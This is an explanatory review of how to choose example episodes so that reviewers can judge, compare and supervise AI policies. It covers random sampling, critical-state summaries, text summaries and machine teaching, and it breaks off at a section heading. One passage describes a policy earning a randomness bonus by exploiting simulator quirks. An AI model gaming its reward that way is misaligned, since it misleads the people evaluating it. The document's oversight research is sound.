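# Choosing which example behaviors to show people so they can judge an AI policy

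## What reviewers must decide and what a random sample can tell them

People who build, buy or supervise an AI system usually have to judge it from examples, because it will meet far more situations than anyone can watch. The system may steer a car, play a game or carry out tasks on a computer. A person or program picks a small number of recordings, and a reviewer looks at them and reaches a decision. How to pick the recordings became a separate research problem around 2018 in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Most of the controlled experiments date from the years just after and use small games or simulated driving. Organisations that test language-model agents (AI systems that work through a task by writing text and calling software tools) now face the same problem on a larger scale.

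A reviewer might have one hour and ten thousand recorded episodes, where an episode is one run of the system from start to finish. If the system plays a simple game and each recording lasts a minute, the reviewer can watch sixty. If the system is a language-model agent, the reviewer can check only two or three. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators who checked the errors that automated judges had flagged needed about 20 minutes per episode on one benchmark and about 30 on another that involved writing code. More careful work takes longer. *MAADBench* (2026) cites a dataset in which one annotator spent 35 minutes on an average episode and four further checks took 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 minutes.

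The figure of ten thousand is also realistic. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early case study in which the British government's testers ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises. This produced 6,390 transcripts, the written records of what an agent said and did, many of them as long as a novel. Such evaluations are still getting longer and more complex, according to *Transect* (2026), which presents software for condensing transcripts into reports.

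### States, actions and rewards

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the field's standard terms. A cleaning robot that has to cross a room to its charging dock illustrates them. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, meaning the square it stands on and what lies around it. An action is a move to a neighboring square. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that picks an action in each state. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number the designers use to mark good and bad outcomes. In this example, the robot loses 1 point for every move, gains 20 for reaching the dock, and loses 100 for falling down the stairwell, which ends the episode.

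The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot is on open floor, four moves from the dock, and its policy takes the direct route. Moving towards the dock has a Q-value of 20 − 4 = 16. Stepping backwards first makes the trip six moves long, so its Q-value is 20 − 6 = 14, two points lower. On a square beside the stairwell, also four moves from the dock, the direct move is still worth 16, but moving into the stairwell is worth −101. Researchers call a state like this critical, and the next section covers methods for finding such states.

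Language-model agents fit the scheme loosely. The state is the transcript so far, and the action is the next message or tool call. But these agents usually do not have Q-values, so a method that needs Q-values cannot be applied to them directly.

### Four verdicts

A reviewer may have to judge whether to deploy a policy, which of two policies is better, when to take control from a running policy, or how often a policy fails. Each judgment calls for different examples.

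A single episode can be enough to decide whether to deploy a policy. If the robot drives into an open stairwell in good light, the building manager may turn it down regardless of the other episodes. The useful examples show situations where a mistake would have serious consequences, and another thousand clean crossings of an empty floor add very little. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a self-driving car. A passenger who hears that the car has gone a million miles without an accident still does not know which situations it cannot handle.

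A reviewer choosing between two robots needs to see where their behavior differs. An episode in which both fall down the same stairwell is alarming but doesn't help the reviewer choose. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) suggest emphasizing important states when the user is looking for an agent's blind spots, and differences between agents when the user has to pick one. The reviewer also needs some sense of how common each difference is, because a robot that is better near stairs but worse on carpet may be the wrong choice for a carpeted home without stairs.

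Someone who supervises a running robot with a hand on the stop button needs to recognize trouble before it happens. To learn this, the supervisor needs examples of situations the policy handles and similar-looking ones it does not. Seeing only failures would teach the supervisor to press the button everywhere. Average performance is also little help in deciding when to intervene. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies that crashed at nearly the same rate, once per 700 timesteps for one and once per 640 for the other, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the stronger one had learned to manage.

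To estimate how often a policy fails, a reviewer needs the number of failures, the number of episodes, and a reason to think those episodes resemble the rest. The details of each episode hardly matter beyond whether the policy failed. This is the only one of the four verdicts that strictly requires a representative sample. However, the failure rate also affects the other verdicts, since many people would deploy a robot that gets stuck once a year but not one that gets stuck once a day.

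### What random episodes establish

A simple way to choose episodes is to draw them at random, with each equally likely to be selected. On average, the share of failures in the sample then equals the share in the whole collection. This method requires neither Q-values nor a theory of what failure looks like. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) use random episodes as the baseline for their own method because looking at random runs is common practice. Random sampling works well for frequent problems. One agent in the AI Security Institute's case study refused to carry out the task in 10% of its attempts, and a random sample of 30 of its transcripts would have only about a 4% chance of containing no refusals.

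The sample does have to be random. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested people's ability to pick the better of two Pac-Man players from short clips. One condition used the first clips recorded, much as if a viewer had watched until time ran out. Those clips misled people most when the two players were furthest apart in skill. Participants often described the strongest player's play as risky, so Amir and Amir guess that it happened to take more risks early on.

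The unit being sampled also matters. Picking random moments, as some studies do, favors long episodes. If one robot falls down the stairs after three moves and another wanders for thirty, a random moment is ten times as likely to come from the second. To estimate the failure rate per episode, reviewers need a random sample of episodes.

Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If each episode has probability p of containing a failure, the chance that n independent episodes contain none is (1 − p)^n. If a policy fails in one of every 1,000 episodes, 10,000 recordings would contain about ten failures, but a reviewer who watched 100 of them at random would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing none.

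The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit, at 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Medical researchers have long used this limit for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact form, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the 3/n shortcut, known as the rule of three, to the medical literature of 1975. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, applies the limit to robot trials. It is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

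| Random episodes, all clean | Chance of such a sample if 1 in 1,000 fails | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Time to read them at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 63% | 1 hour |
| 20 | 98.0% | 13.9% | 7 hours |
| 100 | 90.5% | 3.0% | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.30% | 333 hours |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.10% | 1,000 hours |

The 95% is easy to misread. It means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a clean run of 3,000 would turn up no more than 5% of the time. And the limit is no estimate of the rate. Nobody who watches three good episodes should conclude that the policy fails 63% of the time, only that three episodes cannot exclude it. (If the reviewer cared only about the ten thousand recordings, and not about the policy's future runs, about 2,600 would do.)

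All of this assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a study reports zero events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. A reviewer who spots only half of the failures needs 6,000 episodes instead of 3,000, and might spot even fewer when a transcript is as long as a novel.

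The episodes also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous running, in which case fifty trials provide less information than fifty independent ones. A clean record can also include few examples of some situations. If only 100 of the robot's 3,000 clean crossings went past the stairwell, the upper limit on the failure rate for those crossings is 3%, thirty times the overall limit.

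More fundamentally, a random sample represents only the collection it came from. Frost and colleagues give the example of an agent that always starts in the top-left room during training and takes almost the same path to its goal each time. No recording shows the top-right room, so a reviewer who watched them all still wouldn't know how the agent would behave if it had to start there after deployment.

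The scale of deployment makes the shortage worse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If one query in a million triggers some harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times. The paper's method measures the probability that each test query triggers the bad behavior, even when that probability is tiny, and then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. In 86% of the misuse tests, forecasts made from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000. Such forecasts help reviewers judge how often a behavior will occur if the test queries resemble real ones, but the other verdicts require examples that reviewers can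 look at.

Comparing two policies by random sampling takes many trials even when failures are common. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy, for a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents operate robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the first attempt in 50.0% of 120 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. With so few trials, that difference is well within chance; the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra alone ran from 41.2% to 58.8%. For the two driving policies of Huang and colleagues, the same kind of calculation, with each timestep counted as an independent trial, gives about 1.3 million timesteps per policy, which is more than anyone will watch.

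### What a selection rule gives up

An alternative to random sampling is to search for failures deliberately. A selection rule is any procedure that decides which episodes the reviewer sees, and a good one might find all ten failures among the ten thousand recordings. Adding ten ordinary episodes makes a small and very informative review set, but the policy fails in half of it. The true failure rate is one in 1,000, so the set overstates it five hundredfold, and the reviewer can't tell this from the twenty episodes alone.

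Every method in the following sections makes a version of this trade-off. The better a rule is at finding informative cases, the less its selection reflects how often each kind of case occurs. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend the trade-off for some purposes. For example, if mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but matter a great deal, analysts should sample those conversations at a higher rate. This does no harm as long as someone keeps track of the true rate. Without it, people can misjudge how much a single event matters. Amir and Amir found that some participants justified their choice of player by pointing to a specific event in a clip, and they concluded that summaries should convey how likely each state is. If the person who built the set knows how likely each episode was to enter it, they can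 recover the overall rate with corrections described in the section on assembling a review set. They generally can't do this if the episodes came from an open-ended search.

### How studies score verdicts

Researchers compare ways of choosing examples by showing people the examples and then giving them a test. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the test was to choose the better policy, which is close to a real verdict and has a right answer. Participants saw clips of two Pac-Man players, picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents if that player had the higher average score.

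Another popular method is to have people predict the agent's next action. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a summary of a policy and then predicted its actions in states the summary had left out. Participants in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) also predicted what the agent would do next, and those in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) did so before and after an explanation, to measure what the explanation had added. These predictions are easy to check, but Gyevnar and Towers note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the answer may be easy to guess and that single actions explain little about a policy that takes hundreds or thousands of them. For example, if the cleaning robot heads for the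 dock in 95% of states, a participant who always answers "towards the dock" scores 95% without knowing what the robot does near the stairs.

Frost and colleagues asked people to predict whether the agent would reach its goal from an unfamiliar starting position. Huang and colleagues asked participants whether they would take control in a particular state, and counted taking over as correct where the choice of action mattered and the examples gave reason to expect a mistake. Neither task tests whether people know how often the policy fails overall, so a method could do well on both and leave people with a badly wrong idea of the failure rate.

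Many studies also ask people to rate their trust or confidence, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Gyevnar and Towers object that these ratings are opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works, though they would still collect them to see whether they agree with objective scores. The two differed in one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, where people chose the better player significantly more often after seeing clips of important moments than after seeing random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that a short summary can seem sufficient to people who do not know what it leaves out.

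## Showing the states where the choice of action matters most

The cleaning robot loses two points if it makes its worst move on open floor, but 117 if it makes its worst move beside the stairwell. A reviewer who can watch only a few moments should probably watch the robot beside the stairwell. In 2018, two research groups turned this idea into rules for selecting states. Both looked for states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome, which Huang and colleagues called critical states and Amir and Amir called important states. The groups measured that difference in different ways, so their rules can select different states to show.

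### Measuring how much an action matters

Amir and Amir score a state by subtracting the lowest Q-value among its available actions from the highest. Saulières traces this measure to work from 1996. Other researchers had already used it to decide when one program should advise another that was still learning.

Huang and colleagues subtract the average Q-value from the highest, which gives the expected loss from acting at random instead of taking the best action. They also offer a definition that uses entropy instead of Q-values. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action. With four actions, it reaches a maximum of 1.39 if the policy picks each equally often. A state counts as critical if its entropy falls below a chosen threshold, meaning the policy strongly prefers one or a few actions.

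For example, a robot might have four possible actions in each of two states. In state A, it is passing an open stairwell and the Q-values are 10, 9, 9 and −20, so three moves are fine and one is a disaster. In state B, it is crossing a narrow plank and the Q-values are 10, −10, −10 and −10, so only one move is right.

| Measure | State A | State B | More critical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst Q-value | 30 | 20 | A |
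| Best minus average Q-value | 8 | 15 | B |
| Best minus second-best Q-value | 1 | 20 | B |
| Entropy (lower is more critical) | 0.98 | 0.00 | B |

The entropy figures are for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, a common form for policies that keep some randomness. A reviewer worried about disasters might prefer to see state A, because its worst action leads to a larger loss. But a policy that acted at random would succeed in A three times out of four and in B only once in four, so a correct move in B is better evidence that the policy has learned something.

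The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values can depend on an action that the policy would never take. Amir and Amir, whose version of Pac-Man had only four actions, acknowledge that this makes the measure unsuitable for tasks with many. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used a version with nine joystick commands, some of which had the same effect. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain commands, and the Q-value of an action that an agent has hardly tried can be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore used the difference between the two highest Q-values. This avoids the unreliable estimates, but it gives a score of zero to any state where two actions tie for best, even if every other action is fatal.

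The entropy definition requires a policy trained to act randomly where the choice of action makes little difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even when other actions would do just as well. Every state then looks critical. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues added a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy learned to act purposefully only where the choice mattered. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) used a similar bonus when it applied the method to simulated climate policy.

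Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of a simulator. For example, it might vary a steering command only beyond the limit where the simulator cuts it off. The policy would then look undecided even though the car made the same turn each time.

### From scores to a short set of clips

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir built on their score, chooses clips while the policy plays. In their experiments, it chose five clips from 50 games. It scores each state as the game reaches it. Any state can enter the summary until there are five clips. After that, a new state enters only if its score is higher than the lowest in the summary, and it replaces the clip with that lowest score.

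Viewers would learn very little from a single frame, so HIGHLIGHTS shows each chosen state within a clip of 40 states, the last ten of which come after it. To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm ignores the next 50 states after each choice. It can therefore skip a state with a higher score that comes 20 steps later, and the clip ends too early to show it.

The basic algorithm can also fill the summary with five versions of the same situation. Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state's score with that of the most similar state already in the summary, rather than with the lowest score. Suppose the five scores are 30, 28, 25, 12 and 9, and a new state scores 20. The basic algorithm would replace the state that scored 9. If the new state most resembles the one that scored 28, the variant rejects it and keeps the state that scored 9, which may be the summary's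 only example of a different kind of situation. A new state that scores 11 would replace the state that scored 9 if it resembled that state most.

Huber and colleagues changed the procedure to work on a recording. They saved 10,000 steps of play for each agent, sorted the states by score and added them to the summary from the highest score down, skipping any that looked too much like a state already included. Because this version ranks all the recorded states before choosing any, it does not miss a high-scoring state that comes soon after a lower-scoring one.

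Huang and colleagues also started from 10,000 recorded timesteps. They kept the 10% with the highest scores, grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters by similarity, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. They measured similarity using the last internal layer of the policy's neural network. This means nobody has to define similarity by hand, but if the network represents two situations alike, they could end up in the same cluster even though they look very different to a person, and the reviewer would see at most one of them.

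### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips that did not show the score and chose the better player in each pair. Each person made nine choices, one for each of the three pairs with each of the three types of summary. The odds of choosing the better player were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips recorded, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips.

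The larger number is high largely because the first clips misled people, so random clips are the fairer comparison. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise this to 78%. The difference was significant only when people chose between the 400-game and 2,000-game players. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker players were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even from random clips.

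The second experiment had 48 new participants and compared random clips with both versions of HIGHLIGHTS. Both versions beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic one and 5.15 for the diverse one. The two versions differed significantly only in the hardest comparison, between the 200-game and 400-game players, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse version as with the basic one. People explaining their choice there often mentioned a clip in which ghosts ate the weaker player. Everyone apparently saw the same diverse summary of each player, so that one clip may account for much of the result.

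Huber and colleagues repeated the test with players controlled by neural networks. One of their three agents had the standard rewards, one got rewards only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The researchers divided 133 participants into four groups, two of which saw plain clips. People picked the better agent in an average of 2.1 of three comparisons with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.63 with random clips, which is hardly better than the 1.5 they would get by guessing. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were also better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy.

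These results agree, but they come from closely related experiments. Ofra Amir co-wrote both papers, and in all three experiments online workers judged Pac-Man players. The experiments give good evidence that critical states help people compare policies in a game whose dangers everyone can recognize. They do not test whether critical states would help a reviewer make a better decision about a language-model agent.

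Huang and colleagues studied supervision by showing 60 people two driving policies. One group saw ten critical states, another saw random states and the third watched a one-minute recording. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy in nine traffic situations. Only the group that had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy. Some of that policy's critical states revealed that it was worse, because they showed ordinary situations in which the choice of steering mattered little.

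In their trust ratings, people who had seen critical states tended to favor the better policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy in the seven situations where the choice of action mattered. Huang and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since unnecessary interventions waste a robot's abilities. But the worse policy failed in at least two of those situations, where a supervisor would have been wrong to trust it more.

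### Adding explanations and replacing clips with text

A clip shows what a policy does in a critical state, but viewers have to work out the reason for themselves. Huber and colleagues added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. Two of their four groups saw clips with these maps, one using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and the other random clips. The maps did not significantly improve people's scores on either task. The average score for written descriptions of the agents' strategies rose from 1.50 to 2.13, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

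Most participants did not mention the saliency maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, when it had not yet learned what to look at. Choosing better clips had a much larger effect than adding the maps. In the groups with saliency maps, the average score for naming important objects was 2.55 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 0.73 with random ones. In a 2022 summary of the work, Huber and colleagues point out that any study of how to explain single decisions must first choose which decisions to explain, and that this choice may affect the results.

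Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried a more direct explanation. They split each Q-value into the rewards it came from and showed the parts as bars. For a driving agent, the bars might show how much of an action's value came from going faster and how much from changing lanes. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, for example whether it gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study 159.

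The bars helped in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars beat random clips in Pac-Man but made no significant difference in the driving game, possibly because the agents there had few ways to behave differently. When people had the bars, showing critical states instead of random ones did not significantly improve results overall, though it may have helped in close cases. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people identified this preference 55% of the time with bars and critical states, 44% with bars and random states, and 26% with critical states alone. Septon and colleagues suspect that the bars suited this task unusually well, because people had to identify the agent's preferences and the bars displayed them, whereas a reviewer deciding whether to deploy the car would also need to know whether it crashes.

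More recent work replaces the clips with text. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of each agent in simple gridworlds, with tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. A program turned every observation and action into a sentence, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote ten summaries of the result. The method measures how close each summary is in meaning to the average of all ten and keeps the fifth closest, as a compromise between general statements and specific details. It does not use Q-values, so it can describe behavior in states whose importance the policy never learned. However, if only one of the ten summaries mentions a rare failure, the reader will probably not learn about it.

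To check the text, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. When the students judged the model's points, its score was 82%. Every student who judged the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles" rejected it. Such a claim sounds reasonable, and a reader with only the text cannot tell that it is wrong.

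In the user study, 192 people compared the text with a video made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and 75.5% preferred the text. They also matched a summary to the right agent from three short videos. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly on any of the three matching questions, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) extended the method to nine policies, including one that plays a survival game with very long episodes. For these episodes, the model summarizes parts of the record and then summarizes those summaries.

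Written explanations can therefore gain readers' trust without improving their judgment. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that plausible explanations may raise trust even if they do not reflect how the agent makes decisions. One safeguard is to test the text against recorded behavior. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) generates lists of conditions under which a policy takes each action and checks how well they represent the data. Admoni and colleagues (2025) suggested another safeguard, attaching clips to each pattern the model describes so that readers could see the evidence for a sentence before relying on it.

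### Confidence and accuracy

Most of these studies asked people how confident they were in their answers. A good summary should raise people's confidence when it makes them more accurate and lower it when the examples are too few or too similar to settle the question, but the results did not follow this pattern.

| Study | Comparison | More accurate | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, first experiment | Critical or random clips, 400-game and 2,000-game players | Critical clips | No difference |
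| Amir and Amir, second experiment | Critical or random clips, all players | Critical clips | No difference |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment | Diverse or basic HIGHLIGHTS, hardest choice | Diverse | Diverse |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment | Diverse or basic HIGHLIGHTS, easiest choice | No difference | Diverse |
| Septon and colleagues, driving | With or without reward bars | With bars | No difference |
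| Admoni and colleagues | Text or clips, third matching question | No difference | Text |

Confidence and accuracy rose together in only one of these six comparisons. In three others, people gave better answers without becoming more confident. This is fairly harmless, although an underconfident reviewer may ask for more examples than necessary. The remaining two are more worrying, because a different summary made people more confident but no more accurate. In the text study, the extra confidence appeared for an agent that could see only a small area around itself. The text described its strategy as following the right-hand wall, and some participants said they liked being told such things instead of having to interpret a video.

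Someone preparing examples for a reviewer therefore can't use the reviewer's confidence to check whether the examples were sufficient. The studies could detect the mismatch because the experimenters knew the right answers. A company choosing between two policies usually doesn't know them, so it would need to test its reviewers on policies whose performance it has already measured.

### Dangers missing from the policy's own values

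Scores based on entropy or Q-values depend on what the policy has learned. Suppose an open stairwell looks the same as a dark rug on the cleaning robot's camera, and the robot never fell during training. Its Q-values beside the stairwell would then be the same as on open floor, so the state would score 2 instead of 117. A summary of critical states would leave it out, even though the building manager needs to see the stairwell more than any other place.

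A summary can still reveal some mistakes. If the policy has learned that a state is important but chooses the wrong action there, the state gets a high score and the viewer sees the error. Viewers can detect dangers the policy has not learned about only from their absence in the summary. Huang and colleagues expected reviewers to notice such gaps. If a self-driving car's critical states included no red lights, a reviewer might decide not to use the car, or at least be ready to brake at traffic lights.

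They tested this idea with 72 people and the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They put together sets of critical states by hand instead of using a trained policy, and each set had at most one kind of error. One set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, and people who saw it trusted the policy much less. Another set left out the states in which the paddle had to move up at once to reach the ball, which suggested that the policy would miss such balls. People who saw this set did not trust the policy significantly less than people who saw a complete and correct set. They were somewhat more inclined to take control, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

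Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Real tasks would make it harder to notice what is missing, because a task like driving has a great many kinds of critical state, while Pong has only a few. If a summary has room for ten states and none of them shows a red light, the viewer can't tell whether the car has not learned about red lights or ten other states simply had higher scores.

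The problem is likely to be worst for weak policies, which reviewers most need to reject. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only when the clips showed the strongest player. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker players may have had fewer skills to show, or that their less accurate Q-values may have led the algorithm to choose worse clips. Even a strong policy's values can be wrong in situations absent from its training.

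Several remedies would make the choice of states less dependent on the policy under review. Amir and Amir propose combining different agents' scores. If four robots score the stairwell at 2 and a fifth, which has learned about stairs, scores it at 117, the average is 25, far above the score of 2 for open floor. This works only if at least one agent has learned about the danger. Five robots with the same camera and the same training rooms would probably all miss it.

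Another method is to measure what happens after different actions instead of relying on the policy's estimates. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each state, the study drew alternative actions from the agent, let the agent continue from each one to the end of the task, and calculated how much the final reward varied. Across 294 states from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome in more than half. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this means that between 20% and 80% of the alternatives led to a right answer.

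In these agents, critical states had higher entropy than other states, the reverse of Huang's definition. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. Huang and colleagues measure how much a policy would lose by acting at random, and they trained their policies to be decisive where that loss was large. Shen and colleagues measure how much the outcome varies among the actions the agent might actually choose. An agent that is about as likely to choose a good search as a bad one has high entropy, and its result depends on which it picks.

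Shen and colleagues developed their measure to make training more efficient, but it could also pick out steps for a reviewer to read, and it works without Q-values. It would still miss some dangers. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain state, all the alternatives end in the same failure, so the reward does not vary and the state looks unimportant.

Forcing the policy to do something it would not normally do avoids this problem. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) randomly changes a policy's actions while it runs and observes how the changes affect the total reward. In a simulated building, a random push towards the stairwell would reveal the drop regardless of the robot's Q-values. The simulation would have to include the stairwell, and the same test would be dangerous with a real robot and real stairs.

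Another option is to compare the policy with a better one. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy would improve its performance most. In a simple game where an agent must fetch a key to open a door, the method used a language model's feedback on past episodes to produce an improved policy, then looked for the states where the improvement mattered. It identified the key pickup and some earlier states that were critical only because the original policy handled them badly. A language model asked directly which steps deserved credit identified the key pickup but missed the earlier states, even though it had information about the original policy.

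Huang and colleagues suggest keeping the scores as they are and showing viewers additional states, critical or not, to correct wrong guesses about what the policy has learned. A reviewer could also list dangerous situations before seeing any examples, then ask to see what the policy does in each. The building manager would certainly list the stairwell, whatever the robot's Q-values were. But the list can include only dangers the reviewer thinks of. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own method, which assumes that viewers know the task well enough to recognize a critical state. They consider this assumption reasonable for supervising cars and factory robots but less so for more complex tasks.

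## Choosing demonstrations that teach what the policy is aiming for

Clips of critical states show what a policy does in a few important places, and the reviewer has to guess what it does everywhere else. Those guesses should improve if the reviewer knows what the policy is aiming for. Someone who knows how far a delivery taxi will drive to avoid mud can predict its route on a map they have never seen. Several research groups have therefore treated the choice of examples as a problem of teaching the reviewer the policy's goals.

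### Teaching as the reverse of learning

Machine teaching starts with a model and looks for the smallest set of examples that would lead a particular learner to it, whereas machine learning starts with examples and looks for a model that fits them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a threshold between 0 and 1, with points above it labeled positive and points below it negative. A learner that receives random labeled points needs about 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner that can choose which points to ask about needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two points, one just below it and one just above. The size of the smallest sufficient set is called the teaching dimension, which here is two however precise the answer has to be.

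Examples can help people learn even what a teacher could state directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but can't put that knowledge straight into a student's head, and so has to pick good samples. Similarly, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people given a reward function as a list of numbers would struggle to work out the resulting behavior, especially if the list is long.

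The teacher also has to know how the student learns. If the lesson is the slope of a straight line through the origin, one point on the line is enough for a learner that uses ordinary least squares. But some learners shrink their estimates towards zero, and the same point would teach them too shallow a slope. Zhu and colleagues show that the teacher can correct for this by placing the point off the line, if the teacher knows how strong the shrinkage is. Nobody knows what learning algorithm a human reviewer uses, so research in this area depends heavily on guesses.

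### How a demonstration rules out goals

The taxi has to carry a package across a grid with patches of mud. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features, the number of muddy squares it enters and the number of steps it takes. The viewer knows the features but not their weights. Working out the weights from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning.

The basic inference assumes that the taxi always takes the best route for its reward. Every route it takes must then be at least as good as the routes it could have taken instead. If w is the list of weights, a is the action the taxi took and b is an alternative, then

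w · (μ(a) − μ(b)) ≥ 0

where μ(a) lists the expected total of each feature if the taxi takes action a and then follows its policy. (These totals usually count later steps for less, which the example below ignores.) The inequality divides all possible weights into two halves and keeps one of them, so researchers call the part that remains a half-space. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this result to a paper by Ng and Russell from 2000.

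Suppose the taxi can take a direct route with six steps and one muddy square, or a detour with eight steps and no mud. It takes the detour, which has one fewer muddy square and two more steps, so −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0. If the penalty for each step is 1 point, the penalty for mud must be at least 2. On a second map, avoiding one muddy square would take four extra steps, and the taxi drives through the mud. By the same calculation, the penalty for mud is at most 4.

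Lee and colleagues use a similar example, in which mud actually costs 3. The two demonstrations do not establish that number, but they are enough to predict every choice between one muddy square and a detour, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. Maps with more mud require a more precise estimate:

| Choice on a new map | Taxi (mud costs 3) | Viewer who thinks mud costs 2.5 | Viewer who thinks mud costs 3.5 |
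|---|---|---|---|
| 1 muddy square or 2 extra steps | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| 1 muddy square or 4 extra steps | Mud | Mud | Mud |
| 3 muddy squares or 8 extra steps | Detour | Mud | Detour |
| 3 muddy squares or 10 extra steps | Mud | Mud | Detour |

Both viewers' conclusions fit the two demonstrations, but each viewer makes one wrong prediction. Showing the taxi's choices on the last two maps would correct them, because together they place the penalty for mud between 2.67 and 3.33.

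People can infer only the ratio of the weights from behavior. If the penalties for mud and steps were both ten times as large, the taxi would take the same routes. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies every inequality, since it makes all routes equally good. Lee and colleagues exclude it by fixing the overall size of the weights.

A more serious limitation for a reviewer is that the calculation assumes every action is deliberate. If the taxi drove through the mud because its camera missed it, the half-space would still imply that mud carries a small penalty, and a fault in the taxi's vision would look like a preference.

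### Finding a small set

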